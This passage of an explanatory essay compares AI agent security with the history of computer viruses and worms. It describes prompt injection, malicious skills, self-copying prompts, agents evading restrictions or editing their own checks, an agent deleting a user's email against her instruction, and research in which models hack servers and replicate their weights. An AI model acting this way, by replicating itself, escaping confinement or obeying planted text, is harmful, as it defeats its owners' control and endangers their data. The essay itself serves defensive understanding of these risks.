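But a Windows 95 program did only what its code specified. If a bug made it delete files, a programmer could find the faulty line and correct it. An agent can exceed its instructions even when its code is working as designed and nobody is attacking it, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw deleted her email. By her account, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to ask before acting was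 lost. Antivirus software would not have helped, because there was no hostile program or message to detect.

Newman points out another difference, which leaves agents in a worse position than Windows was in. By 1995 computer scientists knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's difficulty was getting everyone to move to one. But nobody knows how to build a model that reliably ignores planted instructions.

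### Confining the agent

Arguably, the model doesn't have to be trustworthy if the operating system limits what the agent can do. The owner can run the agent under a separate account with access to only one folder, or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk. A firewall can restrict which internet addresses the agent contacts. These controls work the same way whether a dangerous command comes from instructions planted in an email or from the model's own mistake.

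Some evidence suggests that ordinary controls of this kind would help. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted 521 weaknesses described in Reddit posts and GitHub reports about OpenClaw. Problems with access control made up 35.3 percent, exposed data or interfaces 18.4 percent, and injection of all kinds 16.7 percent. The problems users chose to report may not be the most harmful, but most are familiar to anyone who has secured a server.

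Whether a limit lasts depends on where it is set. Yue's instruction to confirm first was text for the model, and it disappeared with the rest of the conversation. A rule in the harness that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have survived. Harness rules have weaknesses too. The security firm Trail of Bits found 24 flaws in OpenClaw in an audit reported in September 2026. None were critical, and the project fixed those that needed action. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), one recurring fault was that the harness checked one thing and then acted on another. Some permissions also failed to carry over from one step of a task to the next. Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor, that it check every access, was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

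An agent like OpenClaw can also modify its own code, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* notes. It can therefore tamper with checks inside the harness that are meant to restrain it. Limits set by the operating system are safer, provided the agent's account cannot change them.

Confinement cannot prevent the misuse of access that an agent needs for its job. If the agent may read and send email, the operating system cannot distinguish a reply the owner wanted from one that a stranger's message prompted. In June 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer whose tests of Qwen appear earlier, gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft but also makes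 a personal assistant less useful.

| What the owner withholds | What this prevents | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private files and accounts | Theft or deletion of anything important | Help with email, calendars and personal documents |
| Text from outsiders | Instructions planted by strangers | Incoming email, web pages and new skills |
| Ways to send data out | Delivery of stolen data to an attacker | Replies, bookings and most use of the web |

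Evidence about these drawbacks comes mostly from practitioners' judgement. McKerchar, who runs information security at Sophos, thinks OpenClaw is safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. He expects that even experienced organisations will struggle to reduce the risk enough and still get useful work from it. Sabin (2026) reported in *🏖️ Forget the sandbox* that by October 2026, as agents got better at evading restrictions, security companies were looking for other methods and trying to keep the agents useful.

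Many OpenClaw users bought a separate small computer, often a Mac Mini, to run it. This protects the files on their main computer, but an agent connected to their email can still delete every message in the account. Restricting an agent's access sacrifices much less usefulness when its job is narrow. An agent that renames scanned invoices needs only one folder and a connection to its model, so its owner loses almost nothing by denying it everything else.

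## How viruses and worms spread among personal computers

Confining a program limits the damage on one machine. Viruses and worms did damage across many machines because every infected computer could infect others, so one owner's carelessness put strangers at risk. A worm, unlike a virus, needs no host program and copies itself over a network. In the earliest careful experiments with viruses, they spread even on shared computers with memory protection, so the lack of this protection on PCs does not fully explain their success there.

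### Cohen's experiments on shared computers

Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, came up with the computer virus on 3 November 1983 as a demonstration for a weekly security seminar. His adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reports that the first one took eight hours to write. It ran on a VAX 11/750 minicomputer running Unix, with separate user accounts and memory protection. Cohen deliberately avoided relying on bugs in Unix, to find out whether the security policy itself was at fault.

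With the administrators' permission, Cohen put the virus in a new program called vd, which drew a diagram of the system's files. He then offered vd to all users on the electronic bulletin board. Anyone who ran vd also ran the virus with their own permissions, so it could infect any program they could change. Other users then spread it further by running those programs. Once someone with full privileges ran an infected program, the virus had full privileges too. As a precaution, Cohen performed each infection by hand, did no damage and cleaned the files afterwards.

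In all five trials, he gained every privilege on the system in under an hour. The fastest took less than five minutes, and the average was under thirty. Even people who knew about the test caught the virus. The virus delayed an infected program by less than half a second, and nobody noticed the delay. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments, including a plan to add logging that could have traced viruses.

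In July 1984 Cohen tried a system that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, a military policy for keeping secrets from people with low clearances. The rules let users read information at or below their own level but write only at or above it. This stops secrets from moving down but lets a virus move up. Someone with a secret clearance may run an unclassified program, and a virus in that program may then alter secret ones. Cohen had never used the computer, a Univac 1108, but after 26 hours on it he demonstrated a virus that crossed to a higher level without exploiting any flaw. The demonstration was slow and involved no ordinary users, so it proved only that such an attack was possible.

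Cohen also measured who shared programs with whom on two Unix systems. A few users, including some the main administrator had not expected, accounted for most of the sharing. Administrators were a particular danger because they tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them, using accounts with special privileges. Cohen suggested that they do their everyday work from separate accounts, a precaution that most owners of Windows XP later neglected.

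Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, explains these results with three properties of useful computer systems:

- Sharing: information can pass from one user to another.
- Transitivity: if it can pass from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol, it can get from Alice to Carol.
- General interpretation: anything a user receives as data can also be run as a program.

A virus can reach everyone connected to its starting point by any chain of sharing if a system allows sharing, lets recipients pass on what they receive (transitivity), and lets data be run as a program (general interpretation). A system without general interpretation is immune, but it can do very little. Cohen thought limits on transitivity were more promising, but found that enforcing them precisely would take an impractical amount of computation. He concluded that isolation was the only policy then known to be provably safe, and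 that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "harmless". Either result would be wrong. Antivirus software can still recognise viruses that somebody has already studied, but the proof means it will always need updating.

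Memory protection would not have helped in any of these experiments, because Cohen's virus needed only the user's own right to change files. The PC's lack of hardware protection made viruses easier to write and hide, but it cannot fully explain the outbreaks on PCs.

### Why the outbreaks happened on PCs

A PC without a network would have been nearly isolated in Cohen's sense, but PC owners swapped disks. *Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and External Attacks* (Bassham and Polk, 1992), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that every virus circulating among the public attacked personal computers, while worms had attacked only multi-user systems. The lack of viruses on multi-user systems was not due to the difficulty of writing them, because Cohen's first virus, which ran on such a system, took only eight hours to write, and some PC viruses took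 far more work.

One explanation for why viruses spread more among personal computers than among multi-user systems is how people exchanged software. Administrators of multi-user systems mostly exchanged source code, the readable text of a program, because their machines differed and each site had to convert the text into a form its own computer could run. PC owners exchanged disks of finished programs, and a program that ran on one PC would run on millions of others. To spread this way, a virus needs both many identical machines and people who swap finished programs.

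A type of computer did not have to be very common to attract viruses. In August 1989 there were 21 known viruses for the IBM PC, 22 for the Atari ST, 18 for the Amiga and 12 for the Macintosh, although IBM-compatible machines were by far the most numerous. Virus writers concentrated on the PC only later.

Unlike viruses, worms needed a network and a computer that could run several programs at once, which PCs running DOS could not do. The Morris worm of 1988 therefore hit networked Unix machines rather than PCs. Bassham and Polk expected this protection to disappear as PCs became more capable, and predicted that worms would reach PCs during the 1990s.

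PCs also had nobody monitoring them. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) points out that many owners were unsophisticated and did not know that sharing disks was risky. An infection could last for months on such a machine.

Elk Cloner, one of the earliest viruses to circulate widely, reached Apple II owners in 1981 through bulletin boards, which were computers that people dialled into to swap programs and messages. Brain, an IBM PC virus from 1986, occupied the boot sector, the part of a floppy disk that the computer runs when it starts up. When someone started a PC with an infected disk in the drive, Brain loaded into memory and copied itself to other disks. Even a disk that contained only letters could carry it, so avoiding suspicious programs was not enough to prevent infection.

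Viruses also spread through documents. Spafford had noted that a data file can carry a virus if an application executes part of its contents. In 1995 the Concept virus spread through Microsoft Word documents using macros, small programs stored in a document to automate tasks. People exchanged documents far more often than programs, and increasingly by email. Abdelaz and Wahba (2002) describe in *System Dynamic Model for Computer Virus Prevalence* how Melissa, a macro virus of 1999, and the Love Bug, a script attached to emails in 2000, used the Outlook email program to send themselves to the victim's contacts.

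According to Bassham and Polk, IBM's mainframe users had already seen something similar in December 1987, when they began receiving an emailed Christmas card with a program attached. When they ran the program, it drew a tree on the screen and sent itself to everyone on their address lists. It brought down IBM's worldwide network and the academic network BITNET. All of these machines had professional administrators, but their users had started exchanging finished programs, as PC owners did.

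### A model of infection and cure

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, adapted a model from the study of human disease to work out when a virus would spread and when it would disappear. In its simplest form, the share of machines infected, i, changes according to this equation:

di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − d·i

The infection rate b is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per week if all the others were clean. As the virus spreads, more of its contacts are with machines that already have it, so the share of machines newly infected each week is b·i(1 − i), where i is the share already infected. The cure rate d is the fraction of infected machines that people clean each week, and cleaned machines can catch the virus again.

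When the virus is rare, 1 − i is close to 1 and the infected share grows at a rate of about b − d. If b is smaller than d, the infection dies out. If b is larger, the infected share rises until new infections balance cures. At that point b(1 − i) = d, which gives i = 1 − d/b.

If b is 0.10 and the cure rate d is 0.08, the infection settles at 1 − 0.08/0.10, or 20 percent of machines. If people then raise the cure rate to 0.12, the outbreak ends, but the infected share takes more than two years to fall from 20 percent to 1 percent. The average infection lasts 12.5 weeks at a cure rate of 0.08 and a little over 8 weeks at 0.12, so people can end the outbreak by finding each infection about four weeks sooner, without making any machine harder to infect.

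These numbers are only illustrative, and the model assumes that any machine is equally likely to infect any other. But people mostly swapped disks with colleagues and friends, so an infected machine's contacts were likely to have the virus already, and the virus took a long time to reach new groups. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, found that this local sharing can slow worldwide spread from exponential to roughly linear growth.

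Heavily connected machines, by contrast, make an infection harder to eradicate, because they catch it often and then pass it to many others, as Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues note in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008). In their version, β is the infection rate for each contact, so b is β multiplied by the average number of contacts. In the simple model, the infection dies out if β/d is below 1 divided by that average. Chakrabarti and colleagues replace the average with λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which machines are in contact. λ is never smaller than the average and can be much larger.

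In a network where one person swaps disks with 100 others, who don't swap with each other, the average number of contacts is about 2. The simple model therefore predicts that the infection will disappear if β is less than half of d. But λ for this network is the square root of 100, or 10, so β has to be less than a tenth of d. This fits Cohen's finding that protecting a few very sociable users would slow a virus considerably.

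Predictions of how far a virus will spread also depend on whether cleaned machines can catch it again. eWeek's *Under the Microscope* describes a dispute over work by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, who had concluded that even a barely infectious virus would spread widely. The mathematical biologist Alun Lloyd objected that their model allowed repeated infection. Repeated infection was realistic for a PC whose owner removed a virus and then reused the same infected disk, but much less so for a machine whose underlying flaw had been repaired.

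### What IBM measured

IBM had unusually good data on real outbreaks because for six years it recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs. White and colleagues thought these PCs were typical of large companies, except that a central team handled every incident. An incident began when a virus got in from outside, and its size was the number of PCs infected before somebody cleaned them. In 1995 well-prepared organisations had about one incident per 1,000 PCs every three months, a rate that had not changed much for several years.

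*How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (Kephart and White, 1992) compares incidents from two periods. The first was the months when organisations in the sample were introducing antivirus software, training in how to recognise and report a virus, and a central team that quickly removed reported infections. The second was 1991, when these measures were well established.

| | While introducing the measures | 1991 |
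|---|---|---|
| Average number of PCs infected per incident | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Incidents that infected no more than one PC | 63% | 80% |
| Incidents that infected more than five PCs | 12% | 2.5% |
| Share of all infected PCs that were in these larger incidents | 59% | 19% |

Most of the improvement came from preventing large incidents. Kephart and White inferred that viruses inside these organisations were below the threshold, so they kept arriving from outside but could not sustain themselves. The comparison has no control group, and IBM sold antivirus software, but the model predicts this result when people find infections sooner. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) proposed going further with a "kill signal", in which staff would respond to each infected machine by also checking the machines it exchanged software with. Home users had no central team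 to report to, and the IBM figures do not cover them.

Incidents in the sample rose much more slowly than some people had predicted. An exponential curve fitted to the first three quarters of 1990 gave a doubling time of 4.7 months and implied a ninefold increase by the end of 1991. The actual increase was 2.5-fold, and a straight line would have predicted it better.

A widely publicised survey by the research firm Dataquest counted organisations with at least one virus incident, and a company with thousands of PCs could hardly avoid having one. The New York Times wrongly reported that 63 percent of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus. Kephart and White corrected this misreading and estimated that it made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

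In early 1992, news reports also exaggerated the threat from Michelangelo, a virus written to overwrite data on 6 March, the artist's birthday. They predicted that it would strike hundreds of thousands of computers, and later millions. White and colleagues estimated that the virus would hit about as many disks that day as ordinary hardware faults would. The scare led many people to check their machines for the first time, and they found three times as many copies of another virus, Stoned, as of Michelangelo.

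White and colleagues found that changes in the PC itself, made for reasons unrelated to viruses, influenced which viruses flourished worldwide more than antivirus software did, although the software worked well within organisations. Brain could not infect hard disks, so it faded once people stopped starting their computers from floppies. Stoned had spread on 5.25-inch disks and declined as PCs switched to 3.5-inch ones. Jerusalem, which infected program files, often stopped Windows 3 from starting, so owners had to get rid of it even if they never learned that they had a virus. Viruses that left Windows working could stay on a PC for as long as nobody looked for them.

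### Worms on a permanently connected network

By 2001 many home and office PCs were connected to the Internet for hours at a time or permanently. A worm could try addresses at random and reach a vulnerable machine anywhere, without waiting for anybody to carry a disk, open a document or run a program. The worms Code Red and Slammer therefore spread much faster than DOS viruses, which had depended on local sharing.

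The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The first version appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order. A second version was identical except that it gave each copy a different list. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours on 19 July, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The growth stopped only because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight.

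Most of these machines were probably not professional web servers. In August 2001, about 21 percent of infected machines had names that indicated a home-style broadband or dial-up connection, and only 1.1 percent had names typical of web, mail or name servers. The rest were unclassifiable, so the conclusion that Code Red mainly hit homes and small businesses is less certain than it sounds. The number of infected machines also rose at about eight in the morning and fell when people went home, and Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. If so, nobody would have thought to maintain those servers.

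It was also hard to count the machines the worm had infected. Between 2 and 16 August, about two million addresses sent out copies of the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Internet providers often gave a machine a new address when it reconnected, so many machines were counted several times. The running totals of exposed Ollama servers, 25 years later, can overcount for the same reason.

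Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, attacked Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, including more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Code Red had to wait for each target to reply before sending itself, but Slammer fitted into a single message that needed no reply.

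| | Form, a boot-sector virus | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it travelled | Floppy disks | Internet connections | Internet connections |
| First seen | Spring 1990 | July 2001 | January 2003 |
| Time to reach most of its victims | About four years to level off | Under 14 hours | About 10 minutes |
| What a victim had to do | Start a PC with an infected disk in the drive | Nothing | Nothing |

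In the epidemic model, cleaning machines stops an infection only if people clean each machine, on average, before it infects another. Based on the early doubling times, they would have had an average of about 53 minutes to clean each machine infected by Code Red and about 12 seconds for Slammer. Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines. White and colleagues had warned in 1995 that networks might one day need defences that responded faster than people could.

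Slammer carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations, put cash machines out of service and disrupted emergency call terminals near Seattle. Both worms mainly attacked computers running Windows NT or its successor, Windows 2000. The memory protection and user accounts in these systems could not stop a message from exploiting a flaw in a program that already had extensive privileges and accepted connections from anyone. Microsoft had fixed both flaws before the worms appeared, but a great many machines did not have the fixes.

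### One operating system on most computers

In August 2003 another worm, Blaster, infected large numbers of home PCs running Windows XP. The next month the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors published a report on the risks of relying on Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity* argued that the company's dominance was a security risk because most of the world's computers ran Windows and so were vulnerable to the same attack at the same time. Farmers face a similar danger when they plant a whole region with one variety of a crop, a practice called monoculture. The report suggested keeping any one operating system to no more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the report, but the argument does not depend on their motives.

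The epidemic model gives some support to the idea that a mix of systems limits the spread of viruses. If only a share s of machines can catch a virus, the infection rate is effectively s·b, and the outbreak dies out when this falls below d. In the example with b at 0.10 and d at 0.08, the virus would disappear if fewer than 80 percent of machines ran the vulnerable system. But this assumes that people swap disks regardless of which kind of computer they own. Amiga owners had little reason to swap programs with PC owners, so each kind of computer could have its own outbreaks, as the virus counts from 1989 suggest.

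Diversity also does much less to slow a fast worm. Halving the number of vulnerable machines would have lengthened Slammer's early doubling time from 8.5 seconds to 17, still far too short for anyone to respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that a similar worm could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour. Before Slammer, a population that small had seemed too sparse for worms that search at random to spread through, so running less popular software had offered some safety. An attacker can also target several systems at once, as the Morris worm did by carrying versions for two kinds of computer.

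Running several operating systems is also expensive, because staff have to learn, configure and repair all of them, and may do each job less well. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), argue that an organisation can keep one system it knows well and add diversity automatically, by having software vary its internal arrangement from one machine to the next. Windows Vista began doing this in 2007 by loading parts of the system at unpredictable memory addresses, so attacks that relied on a fixed address were likely to fail. This does not help against a macro virus, which uses Word's own features and does not depend on memory addresses.

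Software diversity is better at keeping some machines working than at slowing an attack. If half the vulnerable database servers had run different software, the Slammer worm would have infected the other half almost as quickly. The unaffected servers could have kept working, although the worm's traffic would still have cut some off from their users.

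## How harmful instructions and AI-driven worms could spread

A virus on a 1980s PC had to be a program, and it did nothing until somebody ran it. Agents are easier to infect in one respect, because they may treat any text they read as an instruction. They have Fred Cohen's third property, general interpretation, to an unusual degree, since an email, a web page or a skill's description can work as a program. Attackers can put harmful instructions in a skill that owners install, or write them so that agents pass them on to one another. They can also release a worm that uses a model to decide how to break into machines. Criminals have already published hundreds of malicious skills, but most of the evidence about self-copying text and AI-driven worms comes from laboratories.

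### Skills, the new shared disks

PC owners swapped disks because other people's programs were useful, and agent owners install skills for the same reason. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that an installed skill has the same authority as the agent itself. A malicious skill can therefore act through every account the agent is logged in to.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined 2,556 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public library, and classed 49 (1.9 percent) as likely malicious. One collected credit card details and made purchases without asking, and another planted an attacker's text in the agent's memory. Security companies reported much higher rates in early February 2026. Bitdefender found harmful code in about 17 percent of the skills it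 analysed, according to Unit 42. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it checked (12 percent).

Duplicates probably explain much of this difference. More than 300 of the skills in Koi's report followed the same pattern, and Unit 42 describes a publisher who put identical harmful code into most of its skills. If a library has 2,500 harmless skills and one criminal uploads 300 copies of the same malicious skill, the malicious share rises from zero to almost 11 percent, although owners face only one new attack. An audit just before the upload would find none of the copies. The ICLR audit and Koi's covered libraries of similar size, so they were probably done close together, but even a few days between them would leave time for such an upload.

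The counts also used different definitions. The ICLR audit judged skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of common security risks in software built on language models, while the companies mainly counted malware. The broader list should have produced a higher count, so it does not explain why the ICLR figure is the lowest. The audit may have missed skills that fetched their harmful part from another website. None of these percentages is the chance that an owner will install a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people download.

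After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the library from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for stock traders and led Macs to install programs that steal data.
- One delivered similar malware in a form that the scanners did not examine properly. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
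- One gave financial advice in which every recommendation could earn its publisher a commission.
- One had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, and the publisher then bought a new token cheaply before the agents received any.

ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it checked, so the finding shows that malicious skills could get past the scanners but not how often they did. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such skills.

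The financial adviser skill is probably the hardest of the five for a scanner to catch. Antivirus software looks for harmful code, but this skill's harm was in advice written in ordinary language. Unlike a program on a floppy disk, the skill could also change after people installed it, because the publisher could alter the recommendations from its own website. A scan on the day of publication therefore could not show whether the skill was safe.

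Unlike disk swapping, ClawHub lets staff scan and delete skills in one place, but one upload can reach thousands of people. Most malicious skills do not copy themselves to other agents, so they are Trojan horses (programs that do something harmful besides what they promise) rather than viruses. How many people they harm depends on how many download them before somebody notices. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents all use a popular skill with a dormant instruction to delete data. A single routine-looking email could activate the instruction in many of the agents, without any agent having infected another.

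### Prompts that copy themselves

A prompt injection acts like a virus if the planted text also makes the agent pass that text on. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in March 2024 with a worm they named Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. They used email assistants that save incoming messages and search them for useful material when writing a reply. If an assistant retrieved the planted message and obeyed it, the reply would contain a copy, which the recipient's assistant would then save. The researchers built the assistants themselves and did not attack anyone's real email.

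Other tests used agents that talk to one another directly. In February 2024, a month before Morris II, another group simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, and found that a single doctored image in one agent's memory could start an outbreak. That October, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari got planted text to spread through teams of agents, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Matsuoka's review also covers a self-copying prompt that worked on unmodified agent software, again in a controlled test.

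Such a prompt would keep spreading among real agents only if, as with DOS viruses, each infected agent infected more than one other, on average, before somebody cleaned it. Suppose an infected agent writes to 20 others. If each has a 10 percent chance of obeying and copying the text, an average of two become infected and the outbreak grows. At 3 percent, the average is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. Making models somewhat more resistant could therefore stop an epidemic even if a determined attacker could still compromise a single agent by sending it hundreds of messages.

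The threshold is harder to judge when agents differ. In an invented example from Matsuoka, the infection would die out within either of two kinds of agent alone, but because each kind also infects the other, every generation is about 1.09 times as large as the last. In a simpler version, each infected agent infects an average of 0.7 agents of its own kind and 0.4 of the other, for a total of 1.1. Matsuoka calculates that isolating the agents and limiting what they can store would cut the growth factor from 1.09 to 0.38. An agent that can only draft text can still pass the infection to one with passwords, so protecting only the powerful agents leaves a way for the infection to reach them.

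Many agents depend on a few hosted models, which helps both attackers and defenders. Text that fools one agent will often fool others that use the same model, just as a PC virus could run on millions of similar machines. But the text also passes through the provider's computers every time an agent reads it. A provider that noticed the same strange passage in thousands of customers' requests could block it for everyone within hours. This kind of central blocking wasn't possible for infected floppy disks, nor is it possible for agents that run on downloaded weights.

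### Worms that carry or borrow a model

Self-copying prompts need agents that people have already installed. An AI-driven worm breaks into machines as Code Red did, but it uses a model to work out how to attack each one. The worm therefore needs access to a model. It can carry the weights with it, download them from a public model library, or use a model on a machine it has already taken over.

An AI-driven worm could also use whatever model the victim has installed. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described prototype malware that did this after some human help. Its developer thought the technique would work only on powerful workstations and new PCs with AI chips, because most computers had neither a model nor the hardware to run one.

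In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm they had built into an isolated network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, all deliberately set up with common weaknesses. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. It installed the model on machines with a suitable processor, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to those machines.

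The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human involvement. On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70 percent. The reported figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

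These results do not show how much of an ordinary network such a worm would reach, because every machine was vulnerable by design. But Guan and colleagues also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, which a criminal would include. The worm was far slower than Slammer, taking a week to reach about 20 machines, but unlike Slammer it could attack very different kinds of machine by different routes. Running a mixture of operating systems, as Dan Geer and colleagues recommended in 2003, would therefore offer less protection against a worm like this.

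*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a smaller version of the task. The agent had to break into one server and set up a working copy of a model there. The server ran a web application with a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and it had no other defences. Open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

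| Model | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copies | Success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 42 |
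| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 46 |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, though with only 48 attempts its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 percent. It is an earlier relative of Qwen3.8 27B, which can run on a good home computer. These rates leave out refusals, which makes sense for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Refusals matter more for hosted models, and when they are included, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15 percent of its runs.

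The copies could also continue the attack. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. The demonstration showed that such a chain is possible but didn't measure how often one succeeds. In another set of tests, where the copying agent had to launch the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 attempts.

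In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on separate parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. They concluded that none posed a credible threat yet, but that the models were improving rapidly. Neither they nor Air and colleagues tested whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to.

### Why patching one flaw may not be enough

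Patching the hole that Code Red used made a machine immune to Code Red. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) covers the fear that patching would not stop a worm like Guan's, as well as some experts' view that there was no need to panic. If a worm can look for other weaknesses, the protection from one patch depends on how many weaknesses remain.

Suppose a machine has four independent weaknesses, and the worm has a 30 percent chance of being able to use each one. The probability that all four attempts fail is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the risk of infection is 76 percent. Closing one weakness lowers the risk only to 66 percent, because the probability that the other three attempts fail is 0.7³, or about 0.34. For an ordinary worm that can use only that weakness, closing it lowers the risk from 30 percent to zero.

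A worm's ability to adapt can decide whether an outbreak ends. In the earlier example, each infected machine infected 0.10 others per week, and people cleaned 8 percent of infected machines per week. If every owner closes one of the four weaknesses, the infection rate falls only to about 0.086, still above the cleaning rate of 0.08, so the worm survives. If they close two, the rate falls to 0.067 and the worm dies out. Patching still works against a worm that adapts, but owners have to close more weaknesses.

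The weaknesses of a real machine are unlikely to be independent. A worm skilled enough to exploit one can probably exploit others, in which case closing one would reduce the risk even less. This favours measures that deal with many weaknesses at once. A firewall that refuses incoming connections, for example, blocks every attack that needs one, including attacks on undiscovered flaws. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of network isolation for a similar reason.

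The worm that Guan and colleagues tested also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. The researchers conclude that such worms could sometimes attack before organisations have time to install a patch.

### Anthropic's study of cheap smart devices

A model that needs a data centre's processors can spread to few places. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether small models could instead spread across cheap household devices. They thought this might be only months away.

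The researchers ran three main experiments. In one, a 9-billion-parameter model had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the 22,000 tokens of reasoning behind Willison's drawing would take nearly 16 hours.

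The third experiment came closest to a worm. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to imitate Android devices and placed a self-copying program on one. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, directed the program, which had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and start a working model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

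According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Zhou and Freeman acknowledged several limits. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the success rate is an upper bound for real devices. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. 量子位 reports that it installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. Strictly speaking, then, GLM-5.2 spread another model and did not replicate itself.

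No one showed a model spreading across TV boxes either. The researchers themselves had divided Gemma among the 15 boxes. Even a small model able to carry out every step would not fit on one box, so it would have to take over about 15, split itself among them and keep working when someone unplugged one.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on this task by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. They also found that small models did better when earlier copies left them notes. Success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Even so, they expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. It would be hard to get rid of because it would have no central point to switch off.

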